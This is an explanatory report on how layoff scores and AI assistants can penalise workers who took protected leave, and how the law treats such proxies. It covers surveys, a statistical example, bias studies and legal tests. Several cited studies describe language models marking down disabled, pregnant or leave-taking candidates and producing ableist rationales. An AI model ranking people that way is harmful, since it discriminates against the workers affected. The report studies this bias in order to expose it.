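# Proxy discrimination when AI helps select workers for layoffs

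## What happens when software helps choose who is laid off?

In a layoff, which lawyers call a reduction in force, an employer ends several jobs at once for business reasons. Unlike firing someone for misconduct or bad work, a layoff doesn't require the employer to find fault with anyone, but the employer still has to decide whom to keep. Employers have long based that choice on managers' ratings and seniority. Many now also use a layoff score, which is any number, rank or label that software produces and the employer uses to choose whom to lay off.

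The employer orders the layoffs and is the one workers sue if something goes wrong. Managers rate the staff or check a list that someone else has drawn up. A software vendor may have sold the employer its staff database, monitoring tools or a ready-made scoring model. The newest addition is the AI assistant, a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT that produces text in response to written requests and can carry out tasks on files a user supplies. The business that sets up an AI assistant and gives it its task is called the operator, which in a layoff is normally the employer.

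### From the target number to a ranked list

A layoff usually starts with a decision about how many jobs to cut. Meta, for example, announced in May 2026 that it would cut 8,000 jobs, about 10% of its workforce (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). Companies use finance and planning software at this stage to forecast costs and workload. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 52% said their companies used AI to support workforce planning (O'Bannon, 2026, *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*).

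AI can also be the reason for layoffs, whether or not it helps choose who is laid off. In a survey of more than 300 US executives, company lawyers and human resources (HR) staff by Littler (2026), a law firm that advises employers, 11% said their organisations had reduced the workforce because of actual or expected AI use, and another 4% said they were in the middle of doing so. An employer can replace a team with AI and choose the names by hand, or lose a big customer and use a chatbot to choose them.

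The employer then decides which group of workers to choose from, which lawyers call the decisional unit. Suppose an employer has to cut ten jobs from a customer support department of 50. It could compare all 50 workers with one another, or only the 20 in one office, and each worker competes only with others in the chosen group. This step relies mainly on the staff database, which can sort people by job title, site or salary in seconds.

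The most detailed figures on what managers ask AI to weigh in layoffs come from *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (ResumeTemplates.com, 2026). The résumé-template site commissioned an online survey in July 2026 of 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees. Among those who used AI to help decide layoffs, 80% had it weigh performance and productivity scores, 57% attendance, 42% salary or cost, and 34% whether AI could do the person's job. Smaller shares had it weigh length of service (32%), frequent sick days or medical leave (31%), paid time off (23%) and age (14%).

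Scoring ranks workers by the criteria, and this is the step where the software varies most. The simplest tool is a spreadsheet. Suppose the support department gives half the weight to the last performance rating, 30% to the number of customer requests a worker resolves, and 20% to a skills test, each scored from 0 to 100. A worker with 80, 60 and 70 gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 72. The ten workers with the lowest totals go on the draft list. The method is crude, but a person chose the weights, and anyone with the file can recompute the result or argue that the skills test should count for more.

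With a trained model, a program rather than a person sets the weights. The developer gives the program records of past workers and an outcome for each, such as the rating the worker received a year later, and the program adjusts the weights until its predictions fit those records. The employer then uses the model to score its current staff. A vendor may not disclose how the model works, which leaves the employer with scores and little idea of what produced them.

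Both methods need data, and monitoring software supplies more of it than an annual review. It logs when people work, how fast, and on what. According to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026), a note by a US law firm, workers suing Meta allege that it tracked and ranked records including their keystrokes, emails, documents, browser history and how much each person used AI tools. Meta denies the allegations and says people made the decisions.

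A manager using an AI assistant may not need a formula. They can paste in a staff list and some review notes, or have an assistant with access to company files collect the records, and ask for a ranking from most to least essential. The assistant returns a ranked list with a reason beside each name. But the ranking may not be based on fixed weights, and the same request can produce a somewhat different order the next time. The reasons are also generated text, so they are weak evidence of what determined each worker's rank. An employer that later has to explain why it laid off one worker and kept a colleague is in a worse position with this list than with the spreadsheet.

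### The review, the legal check and the notices

A draft list normally goes to managers, who can remove or swap names and are supposed to catch bad scores. In the ResumeTemplates.com survey, 91% of managers said they would override an AI layoff recommendation they disagreed with. But they can only do that if they review it, and 43% had let AI make a layoff decision with no human review at least occasionally, including 17% who did so often or all the time. Of the managers who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions, 80% let it run unsupervised at least some of the time, compared with 3% of those with no confidence in it.

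HR staff and lawyers then look the list over for legal trouble. Much of what they look for turns on two kinds of protection.

A protected status is a trait that the law forbids employers to act on, such as sex, race, age, pregnancy or disability. An employer may not select a woman for layoff because she is pregnant. Protected leave is time off that workers are legally entitled to take without penalty. The main federal example in the United States is the Family and Medical Leave Act, which lets eligible workers take up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave for reasons such as a serious illness or a new child. Employers may not treat that leave as a "negative factor" in any employment decision, including layoffs, as Carlton Fields puts it. Both protections can apply to the same person, such as a pregnant worker on medical leave, but leave is also protected when pregnancy isn't involved, as with a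 father on parental leave.

The law also distinguishes two ways of discriminating. One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected status. A manager commits it by telling an AI assistant to rank older staff lower or by ranking them lower by hand.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. For example, if an employer kept only the staff who could lift 30 kilograms in a department of desk workers, more women than men would lose their jobs, and the employer would struggle to explain how lifting was relevant to the work. Ortutay and Olson trace the doctrine to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, and to a 1971 Supreme Court ruling.

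Software can also help with this check. The spreadsheet that ranked the support staff can show what share of the women and what share of the men are on the layoff list, if someone runs the comparison. Companies often seem not to have tested the tool itself. In the ResumeTemplates.com survey, 23% of managers said their company had not tested its AI for bias, and another 35% did not know whether it had.

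The last step is notifying the workers. Under the federal WARN Act, an employer with 100 or more workers that lays off 50 or more at a single site generally has to give 60 days' notice. Many employers also offer severance pay in return for a signed promise not to sue. An AI assistant can draft the notices and severance offers, which is probably its least risky use in the process because the employer has already chosen whom to lay off.

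### How common is the use of AI in layoff decisions?

The figures come from surveys, and the most quoted ones come from companies that serve job seekers. These companies have a reason to publish striking numbers about job loss, because worried workers are their customers, though none of them sells layoff software.

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports on a June 2025 poll of 1,342 US managers. About 65% used AI at work, 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them, and 66% of that last group used it for layoffs, which works out to about 40% of all the managers. Among the managers who used AI, 53% said they relied most on ChatGPT, 29% on Microsoft's Copilot and 16% on Google's Gemini. These are general-purpose products, so managers may use them for layoffs even if their employer has never bought a layoff tool.

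A year later ResumeTemplates.com got 59%, reported in its headline as three in five managers, but this doesn't show a sharp rise from the 40%. The survey included only managers who already used AI to help make decisions about their staff, so its result should be compared with Resume Builder's 66%. That would be a slight fall, but the 2026 survey covered only larger companies, and the two surveys are too different to show a trend. If the share of managers who use AI for staff decisions had stayed at its 2025 level, 59% would be about 36% of all managers. That share has probably grown since, so the true figure may well be higher.

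Both polls ran online through Pollfish and relied on managers' own reports. "Use AI to help decide" is also a broad phrase that covers managers who accept an AI ranking without reading it, and perhaps those who have a chatbot tidy up notes on a decision they have already made.

The third résumé company's figure is less usable. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, the source of the workforce-planning figure above, reports that 51% of employers were confident that AI is used fairly in layoffs, 23% had doubts and 26% did not use it in layoff decisions. The 26% is better read as a minimum for those who don't use it, because the question was about fairness, and a hiring manager can have an opinion on that without having used AI in a layoff. The share that does use it could therefore be below 74%.

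Surveys of HR departments and company leaders suggest that AI use is lower, or at least concentrated in other areas. SHRM, the professional association for HR staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, which gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. It found AI in 39% of HR functions, most often in recruiting (27%), with talent management and employee relations among the areas that used it least. SHRM sells courses and credentials on AI in HR, so it has little reason to understate adoption. Littler, which sells legal advice, found AI in HR at 54% of the organisations in its 2026 survey. Both figures cover HR as a whole, so neither measures the share of layoffs in which AI influenced the decision.

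Part of the gap between managers and HR departments may be real. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), a blog post by employment lawyers at Proskauer, treats Resume Builder's results with some caution but draws the lesson that managers may be using AI for personnel decisions more than their employers realise. That fits the tools the managers named, since anyone can open ChatGPT without asking HR. Part of the gap may also come from the polls, which could have drawn managers unusually keen on AI. The surveys can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. They do support the claim that a substantial minority of US managers, perhaps four in ten, have used AI in a layoff decision, and that much of this use involved general-purpose assistants.

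Evidence is firmer on the software that produces the data behind a score. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does not sell software, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and reported the results in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*. It asked about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one, and more than three-quarters reported ten or more. The share reporting at least one averaged 79% across the four European countries surveyed and was 40% in Japan. Not all of this software is AI. The 15 uses include tracking work time and speed and keeping a performance leaderboard, but not choosing people for layoff.

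## How does a layoff score come to penalise people who took leave?

A layoff score penalises leave when it counts something people can only produce at work, without adjusting for weeks of lawful leave. The count then becomes a proxy, a measure that doesn't name a protected status but carries information about it. Yearly output is the clearest example. A worker who took 12 weeks of medical leave has 40 weeks of output, while a colleague who took none has 52. If both produce the same amount each week, the first worker's total is almost a quarter lower, even though no one entered anything about illness.

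The workers suing Meta rely on this theory. Meta disputes their account, and no court has found that it happened. But *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a note by the US law firm Holland & Hart, points out that the underlying problem will remain however the case ends. The same arithmetic applies to any employer that ranks staff by totals.

### What twelve weeks do to a yearly total

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 400 women and 600 men, and cuts the 100 people with the lowest output over the past year. During that year, 100 staff took twelve weeks of protected leave, 70 of them women.

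Among the 900 people who worked the whole year, output is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of them fall between 85 and 115. The leave-takers worked at the same weekly pace but for only 40 of the 52 weeks, so each of their totals is about 77% of what it would have been over a full year. Their mean is therefore 77 and their standard deviation is 11.5.

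The cutoff is the total *t* that exactly 100 people fall below:

900 × Φ((*t* − 100) / 15) + 100 × Φ((*t* − 77) / 11.5) = 100

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations from its mean. The solution is about 76.4. That is 1.57 standard deviations below the mean for full-year staff, so 5.8% of them, or 52 people, fall below it, but it is almost exactly the mean for leave-takers, so 48% of them do.

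The table compares this with a layoff that ranks the same people by weekly pace, assuming that men and women work equally fast.

| Group | Staff | Lose their jobs, by yearly total | Lose their jobs, by weekly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who took leave | 70 | 34 | 7 |
| Men who took leave | 30 | 14 | 3 |
| Women who worked all year | 330 | 19 | 33 |
| Men who worked all year | 570 | 33 | 57 |
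| All women | 400 | 53 (13%) | 40 (10%) |
| All men | 600 | 47 (8%) | 60 (10%) |

Under the yearly total, 38 leave-takers lose their jobs in place of 38 colleagues who worked more slowly. To stay, a leave-taker needed a pace worth about 99 over a full year, which is roughly average, while a full-year worker only had to be faster than the slowest 6%. So a leave-taker with a pace of 98 is laid off while a colleague with a pace of 78 stays.

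The termination rate, the share of a group that loses its jobs, is also higher for women (13%) than for men (8%), entirely because women took most of the leave. Statistical tests can show whether a gap of that size is likely to be due to chance.

The size of the penalty depends on the assumptions, but in each version below leave-takers do much worse than colleagues who work at the same pace. With six weeks of leave instead of twelve, the layoff would remove about 24% of leave-takers and 8% of everyone else. If output varied twice as much from person to person, twelve weeks of leave would matter less, and the figures would be about 22% and 9%. A deeper cut of 300 jobs would remove about 86% of leave-takers and 24% of everyone else.

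### Recent activity and missing ratings

Some scores cover only a short recent period, to reflect how a person works now. A short period makes the effect of leave larger and more arbitrary. Suppose customer support ranks staff by the requests they resolved in the last 13 weeks, and a normal pace is 40 a week. A worker who returned four weeks ago from twelve weeks of leave has resolved 160 requests in that period, while a colleague who worked throughout has resolved 520. Someone who took the same twelve weeks last winter also has 520. The date of the layoff therefore determines which of the two leave-takers is at risk. Anyone who has been on leave for the whole 13 weeks has a count of zero.

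The first weeks back may also be slow, because colleagues have taken over the worker's customers and the worker has to rebuild a workload. For someone who has just returned, those weeks make up most of a 13-week window but a smaller share of a yearly figure.

Ratings cause a different problem. A worker who is away during the annual review may have no rating, and whoever builds the score has to decide how to treat the missing value. The support worker who scored 72 under the department's formula had a last rating of 80, which counted for half the score. If that rating is missing, a spreadsheet that multiplies each cell by its weight treats the empty cell as zero, and the worker's score drops to 32, near the bottom of almost any list.

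Filling the blank with the department's average looks fairer and does much less harm. If the average rating is 65, the same worker scores 64.5. That is still 7.5 points lost for being away in review season, which could be enough to move the worker across the cutoff. Other workers gain. Someone who would have been rated 40 scores 64.5 with the average filled in, instead of 52. So this method mainly hides the differences between leave-takers, at the expense of the good performers, rather than penalising leave-takers as a group.

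### Scores that learn from past decisions

With a trained model, the penalty can come from the outcome it learns to predict, and in that case correcting the inputs won't remove it. Suppose the company in the example trains a model on its own layoff to find which current staff most resemble the people it let go. It has since noticed the problem with totals and replaced them with weekly pace.

The training records now include leave-takers who worked at a pace of 95 and lost their jobs, and full-year staff who worked at the same pace and kept theirs. Because pace can't explain the difference, the program gives heavy weight to signs of the absence, such as three months without logins. The new score then marks down people with a long absence, even though its figures for their work output are correct.

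Past ratings can also penalise leave, though less visibly. If a manager rated people on what they delivered over the year without allowing for leave, the ratings already include the penalty. A model that predicts ratings will reproduce it, and if managers see the model's scores before they write the next round of ratings, the scores may influence those ratings and reinforce the penalty.

The best-known example comes from hiring. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". This could happen even if sex was not one of the criteria.

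### Pay, length of service and use of AI tools

Age affects a score in a similar way. Pay tends to rise over a career, so a score that rewards low cost tends to favour younger staff. Suppose two people each produce 100 units a year. One is 28 and earns $60,000, and the other is 55 and earns $90,000. The first produces 1.67 units per $1,000 of salary and the second 1.11, so a score based on that ratio ranks the younger person higher for the same output. In the ResumeTemplates.com survey, managers who used AI for layoffs were three times as likely to have it weigh salary or cost as to have it weigh age.

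Length of service can penalise leave directly if the staff database counts only months of active service. A worker hired five years ago who has since taken two six-month parental leaves shows four years of service. If the employer favours long service, that worker ranks below a colleague who started on the same day and took no leave. Favouring long service also protects older staff, while treating it as a sign of dated skills puts them at greater risk of layoff.

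Measures of AI-tool use are newer. Butzel's *AI on the Layoff List* (2026), another law firm's note, includes "AI token-usage dashboards" among the inputs that the Meta workers allege. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies count them to see who uses the tools and how much. Because the count is a total, taking leave lowers it. According to Holland & Hart, one of the plaintiffs alleges that her AI-adoption score fell after leave because the system treated her time away as a gap.

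A new tool creates a further difficulty. Suppose an employer introduces a coding assistant at the start of March and in late August ranks staff by the share of working days on which they have used it. Someone who was away for the first twelve of those 26 weeks can't score above 54%, even if they have used the tool every day since. Counting only the days they were at work would correct for the absence itself. But they may also have missed the training and three months of practice, so their score could stay low for a while even after the correction.

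Some of these measures also penalise disabled workers who took no leave. As Butzel summarises the complaint, a worker whose disability reduces their output can't accumulate the activity either, and the complaint does not allege that Meta fed any medical information into an algorithm. A worker who types slowly because of a hand injury will have a low keystroke count however good their work is.

### Why deleting the leave column doesn't help

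An employer that sees the risk may delete the leave column before running the score. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. In the 1,000-worker example, deleting the column would change nothing, because the score never used it and the yearly total already reflected the absence.

When a model uses many columns, some of them can indicate who took leave even after the leave column is deleted. Examples are a quarter with no logins, a blank rating, or a note that a colleague covered the accounts. A model that combines several of these can reconstruct most of the deleted column without anyone intending it.

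Research on anonymised résumés has found the same weakness with other traits. The University of Melbourne's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* reports that women's CVs use more verbs that suggest low power, such as "assist" and "learn", and that machine-learning models can identify a candidate's gender from such differences even after names and pronouns are removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that language models could recover gender and ethnicity from small cultural markers in anonymised résumés, and that they still scored the candidates unequally. *Beyond the Name* (2026) says earlier work had identified the languages a person speaks as the main source of leakage in anonymised profiles.

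*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reviews the research on disability and concludes that leaving the trait out fails disabled candidates, because proxies still reveal it. The problem is probably worse in layoffs than in hiring, because a staff file may hold years of daily records, while a résumé is only a page or two long.

Deleting the leave column can also do harm, because the employer needs it to correct output totals for time away. In the example, roughly a third of the people whose output for the year was about 77 worked at an average pace but took leave. The other two thirds worked all year and were among the slowest people in the company. An employer can use the leave column to divide output by weeks worked and tell the two groups apart. If the column is deleted, the score has to treat them alike.

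If a developer trains a model to predict a sensible outcome, such as next year's weekly pace, and includes weeks of leave in the data, the model will learn to raise the totals of people who were away. If the developer trains it on past dismissals that penalised leave, the model can use the same data to repeat the penalty. Leave records are therefore useful for working out how long someone was at work, but dangerous as a criterion for layoffs. Managers who have AI weigh sick days or medical leave are using them as a criterion.

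### What language models do with gaps and disability

An AI assistant can penalise leave using only a manager's notes, without any column of data. The manager may paste in notes about a worker such as "strong first quarter, then out until July" or "accounts handed to a colleague in spring", and ask the assistant to sort the team from most to least essential. The assistant may then put that worker low because the team evidently managed without them, a conclusion the request encourages.

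It is hard to say how often this happens in layoffs, because the experiments studied hiring. They tested how language models treat a résumé that shows an employment gap or discloses a disability. A staff file holds more evidence of a person's work, which might reduce the effect, but it also holds more detail about their absences.

The most direct test of career gaps is a small study that Shatakshi Bhatnagar and fellow students at the University of Illinois presented in 2025. Moone (2026) describes it for the university's business school in *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening*. The students wrote 20 job descriptions in fields from software to marketing. For each job they wrote a baseline résumé and four versions that each changed one thing. A language model then scored how well each résumé matched the job. An unexplained gap of one or two years lowered the score, as did stuffing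 the résumé with keywords. More polished language and more prestigious employers made no significant difference.

The article gives neither the model's name nor the size of the penalty, and the sample was only about a hundred résumés. The gaps in those résumés were unexplained, which matters for layoffs because an employer that deletes every reference to leave before giving the records to an assistant creates the same kind of gap by removing the reason for the absence.

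Language models give much more favourable answers about employment gaps when asked directly. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models whether a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without, and asked about the opposite claim in separate prompts. Each version ran 30 times in each of 12 languages, giving 720 answers per model. On a scale from −2 (people with gaps perform worse) to +2 (they perform as well), all ten models scored above zero, from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2.

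That is weak reassurance, because a model's answer to a general question is poor evidence of how it will score a particular file. Three of the ten models also did not quite agree that people with gaps do as well, although they firmly disagreed that such people do worse. Nine of the ten leaned towards older workers when asked which age group organisations gain more from hiring, but a request to rank staff by cost would probably still put older workers near the bottom.

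There is more evidence on disability. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 177 occupations. They generated 100 candidates for each occupation, made versions of each candidate that differed only in stated gender, race and disability, and had each model make 70,800 choices between pairs of candidates. Models that had gone through post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and human preferences, chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability. These models chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates.

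On average, the models penalised disability much less than human employers do. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. Some models even favoured disabled candidates. But post-training increased the penalty by 152% across ten pairs of models that differed only in that stage. Wang and colleagues suggest the training data as a likely reason. In the one model family whose data is fully public, disability came up less often than race or gender, and rarely in material that argued for equal treatment.

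The result on missing information probably matters most for people returning from leave. Some of the invented candidates had no work experience, so their résumés had no section to show their skills. Post-training lowered the odds of choosing such candidates by a further 5% to 7% if they were women, Black or disabled, and the reduction was largest for disabled candidates. The models seem to rely on group membership when a file contains little information. A worker who was on leave for a quarter has less in their file than a colleague who worked throughout, but it isn't empty, so the effect in a layoff would presumably be milder.

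Declining to say whether they have a disability can also count against people. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, to choose among three candidates for the same job. The candidates were identical except that they answered the disability question on an application form with "yes", "no" or "I do not want to answer". Over about 102,000 trials in 16 occupations, every model favoured the candidate who answered no. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 ranked those who declined to answer second, while GPT-4o-mini chose them least often. One of Mistral's explanations was that the candidate without a disability "has built a career without needing accommodations".

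A design like this exaggerates the effect, because a slight preference decides every choice when three candidates are otherwise identical, and real colleagues are rarely so alike. It is still informative about close calls, which are common around the cutoff on a layoff list.

The reasons a model writes beside each name can be biased even when the ranking isn't. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined the text that six models produced in 2,820 hiring scenarios, which varied the candidate's disability, gender, nationality and caste. It found ableist content about disabled candidates, and sharp increases in other harms, such as tokenism, when the candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste. In a layoff, such text would end up in the employer's records next to the worker's rank.

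Not every test has found a penalty. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, added signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability to invented CVs based on 100 candidates, then ranked them for five jobs. For every signal, changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the researchers' tolerance. Two other measures gave borderline results, one of them even for the neutral version of the CVs. The ranker compared the wording of each CV with the wording of the job description, which leaves little room for inferences about a person. That is a reason to expect less bias from such a tool than from a chatbot asked for its judgement, so the result can't be assumed to hold for chatbots.

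### Noise around the cutoff

Newer models may have small biases and still be a poor way to choose ten people out of 50, because their rankings change from one run to the next. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs seven times against a fixed list of seven criteria. Neither model's scores or rankings showed a significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin. But single runs missed about 18% of the names on the average shortlist of five for Sol and 30% for Luna, even though the CVs had not changed. The study did not test leave or disability.

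Adding a name or a demographic label changed the shortlists by about as much as running the model again. An employer that ran its list once with the leave notes and once without might therefore mistake ordinary variation between runs for a leave penalty, or miss a real one.

Wording can also affect scores. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and presented the same facts about each in several ways, such as bullet points, paragraphs or AI-polished prose. Six small open models then scored every version. Rewording changed the result of 28% to 46% of the comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model. The best model put the stronger candidate ahead 78% of the time, but still changed its answer in 30% of comparisons.

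Those models are much weaker than the ones managers use now, so the percentages probably overstate the problem. The problem could still plausibly affect people who took leave. Someone who was away for part of the year may have notes from a stand-in manager, or shorter notes in a different style, and a model that reacts to style would score that person differently for reasons unrelated to their work.

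### Older results

Findings about one generation of models often don't hold for the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared fourteen models on matched job applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Every later model showed no racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, and showed no gender gap or favoured women.

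The best-known experiment on parental leave dates from that first generation. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, took 334 real résumés from information technology, teaching and construction and gave them names that suggested a race and a gender. They added a sentence to some résumés explaining a two-year gap as maternity or paternity leave, and a line to others saying that the candidate was pregnant. They asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude whether each résumé suited its job category.

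Claude wrongly rejected women significantly more often when their résumés mentioned a maternity gap or pregnancy than when the same résumés did not, often by more than 30 percentage points. GPT-3.5 and Bard showed no significant penalty for either on the same measure. Claude was also the least accurate overall, at 68% against about 94% for the other two. The university's headline, *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*, fits Claude's results better than those of the other two models. All three models are long out of use, and their results are weak evidence of how a current assistant would behave.

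In the experiment, the models also summarised the résumés, as a manager might summarise a year of review notes. GPT-3.5 mentioned the employment gap in 23% to 65% of its summaries, depending on the job and the candidate's name, and Claude mentioned pregnancy in 80% to 94%. When the models judged the summaries instead of the full résumés, the penalties almost disappeared, even where the summary still mentioned the gap or the pregnancy. Veldanda and colleagues guessed that a summary made it easier for the model to focus on the relevant facts, but they could not look inside the models to check.

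## When does the law treat a neutral measure as the protected status itself?

Output totals, sick days and salary are not protected statuses, so a worker laid off because of one of them usually has to argue disparate impact, and the employer can defend the measure with a business reason. Sometimes, though, a court decides that using the neutral measure amounted to using the protected status itself. The claim then becomes one of disparate treatment, and the business reason is no longer a defence, with narrow exceptions.

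European lawyers call the two claims indirect and direct discrimination. The distinction matters even more in EU law, because direct discrimination there doesn't require intent. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) explains that EU law prohibits direct discrimination outright in most employment cases, but lets an employer justify indirect discrimination if the measure serves a legitimate aim and no less harmful measure would achieve it. Replacing human judgement with software purely to save money probably doesn't count as a legitimate aim.

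### Three accounts of a proxy

Researchers disagree about what makes a measure a stand-in for a status. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared definitions from law and computer science and found a cluster of related concerns rather than a single clear definition. Two ideas that recur are capacity, which is how well someone could work out the status from the measure, and use, which is whether the measure affects the decision. Staff records that list reasons for leave have a high capacity to reveal pregnancy, but a score that ignores those records doesn't use them. The accounts differ mainly in what else they require.

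Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define a neutral practice as proxy discrimination if it falls more heavily on a protected group and is useful at least partly for that reason. Their example is a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that wants African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry a variant. If the insurer added test results to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetics. It isn't a proxy for race, even if most of the people paying more are African American, because adding race to the model would barely change how well membership predicts claims.

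The insurer doesn't have to know any of this. A program that searches for whatever predicts the outcome will find substitutes for a banned trait if the trait carries information that the data don't capture more directly. Prince and Schwarcz consider this virtually inevitable, and they expect that removing the obvious substitutes will only lead the program to less obvious ones. They worry less when the trait merely stands in for something an employer could measure. If a job requires height and the data omit it, a program may infer applicants' sex from their viewing habits because men are taller on average. If the data include everyone's height, inferring sex no longer improves the program's predictions.

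Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram of what causes what. A proxy is something that the protected status influences and that the people drawing the diagram decide should not affect the score. To test a score, they imagine setting the proxy to a fixed value for everyone and letting everything else follow from that. The score is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values *p* and *p′*,

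P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p′*))

Here *R* is the score, *P* is the proxy, and do(*P* = *p*) means setting the proxy to *p* directly. If the proxy is weeks of leave, raising everyone's leave from zero to twelve weeks lowers their yearly output by almost a quarter. A score based on yearly output therefore discriminates by proxy, even if it never used the leave column.

Kilbertus and colleagues also show that deleting the proxy is enough when it doesn't influence any of the other inputs. Leave fails that condition because it lowers output. Their alternative is to keep the proxy and cancel its effect. Suppose that

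score = *a* × yearly output + *b* × weeks of leave

and that each week of leave changes yearly output by *β*. One more week then changes the score by *aβ* + *b*, which is zero if *b* = −*aβ*. For someone who produces 100 units in 52 weeks, *β* is about −1.9. With *a* = 1, the score has to add 1.9 points for every week of leave, or about 23 points for twelve weeks. A flat bonus like this is too generous to slow workers and too small for fast ones.

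People still have to decide which influences are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues call something a "resolving variable" if a status influences it but they accept it as a fair basis for the decision. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they tended to apply to more competitive departments. Anyone who accepts department choice as a fair basis will find no discrimination in the figures. Even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, data on scores, traits and outcomes can't always show whether the status also affects the score in some other way, because two different causal diagrams can fit the same data. This is a serious limit for an outside auditor, but less so for an employer, which knows that people on leave don't produce output.

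The strictest account comes from European law. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argued that lawyers had focused too much on indirect discrimination and that some algorithmic bias is direct. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, developed a test for the clearest cases, which requires that the measure be "inextricably linked" to the status and have significantly influenced the outcome.

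The standard example is pregnancy, which the EU Court of Justice treated as equivalent to sex in *Dekker*. UK judges usually cite *James v Eastleigh*, about a swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state pension age. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age didn't. UK courts derived a test of exact correspondence from the case. Everyone the rule disadvantages must belong to the protected group, but the rule need not disadvantage every member of that group.

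The EU court has been looser. In *WABE*, it said that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though a person might wear a large sign for political reasons. But in *Jyske Finans*, it refused to treat country of birth as ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues concede that the courts have not drawn a clear line.

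### The accounts applied to four measures

The accounts lead to different answers for common measures in layoff scores. The table covers cases where the employer uses each measure to rank staff.

| Measure | Useful because of the status (Prince and Schwarcz) | Passes on an effect of the status (Kilbertus and colleagues) | Inseparable from the status (Weerts and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy leave | Yes, if the score predicts future attendance | Yes | Yes, from sex |
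| Sick days | Partly, for disability | Yes, unless people accept them as a fair basis | No |
| Salary | Not if the aim is to cut payroll | Yes, for age, unless people accept it as a fair basis | No |
| Yearly output, unadjusted | No | Yes, through leave | No |

Whether leave records are useful because of their link to pregnancy or disability depends on what the employer wants to predict. If the score predicts who will be at work most next year, past pregnancy leave may help because some women who took it will have another child, and frequent sick days may help because some of those workers have a chronic illness. Leave records would add less to the prediction if the model included pregnancy and disability. Salary is different when an employer wants to cut payroll, because salary is the amount saved and would predict the saving just as well if the model included age. If the employer instead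 treats a high salary as a sign of outdated skills, salary's usefulness could depend on age.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition leaves out the most common way a layoff score penalises leave, which is by counting yearly output without adjusting for time away, because the employer gains nothing from the penalty. In the 1,000-worker example, the company laid off 38 leave-takers and kept 38 people who worked more slowly. Prince and Schwarcz wrote mainly about insurers, whose predictions can be accurate and still unlawful, whereas a yearly total is a poor guide to how fast someone works. The causal account fits this problem best.

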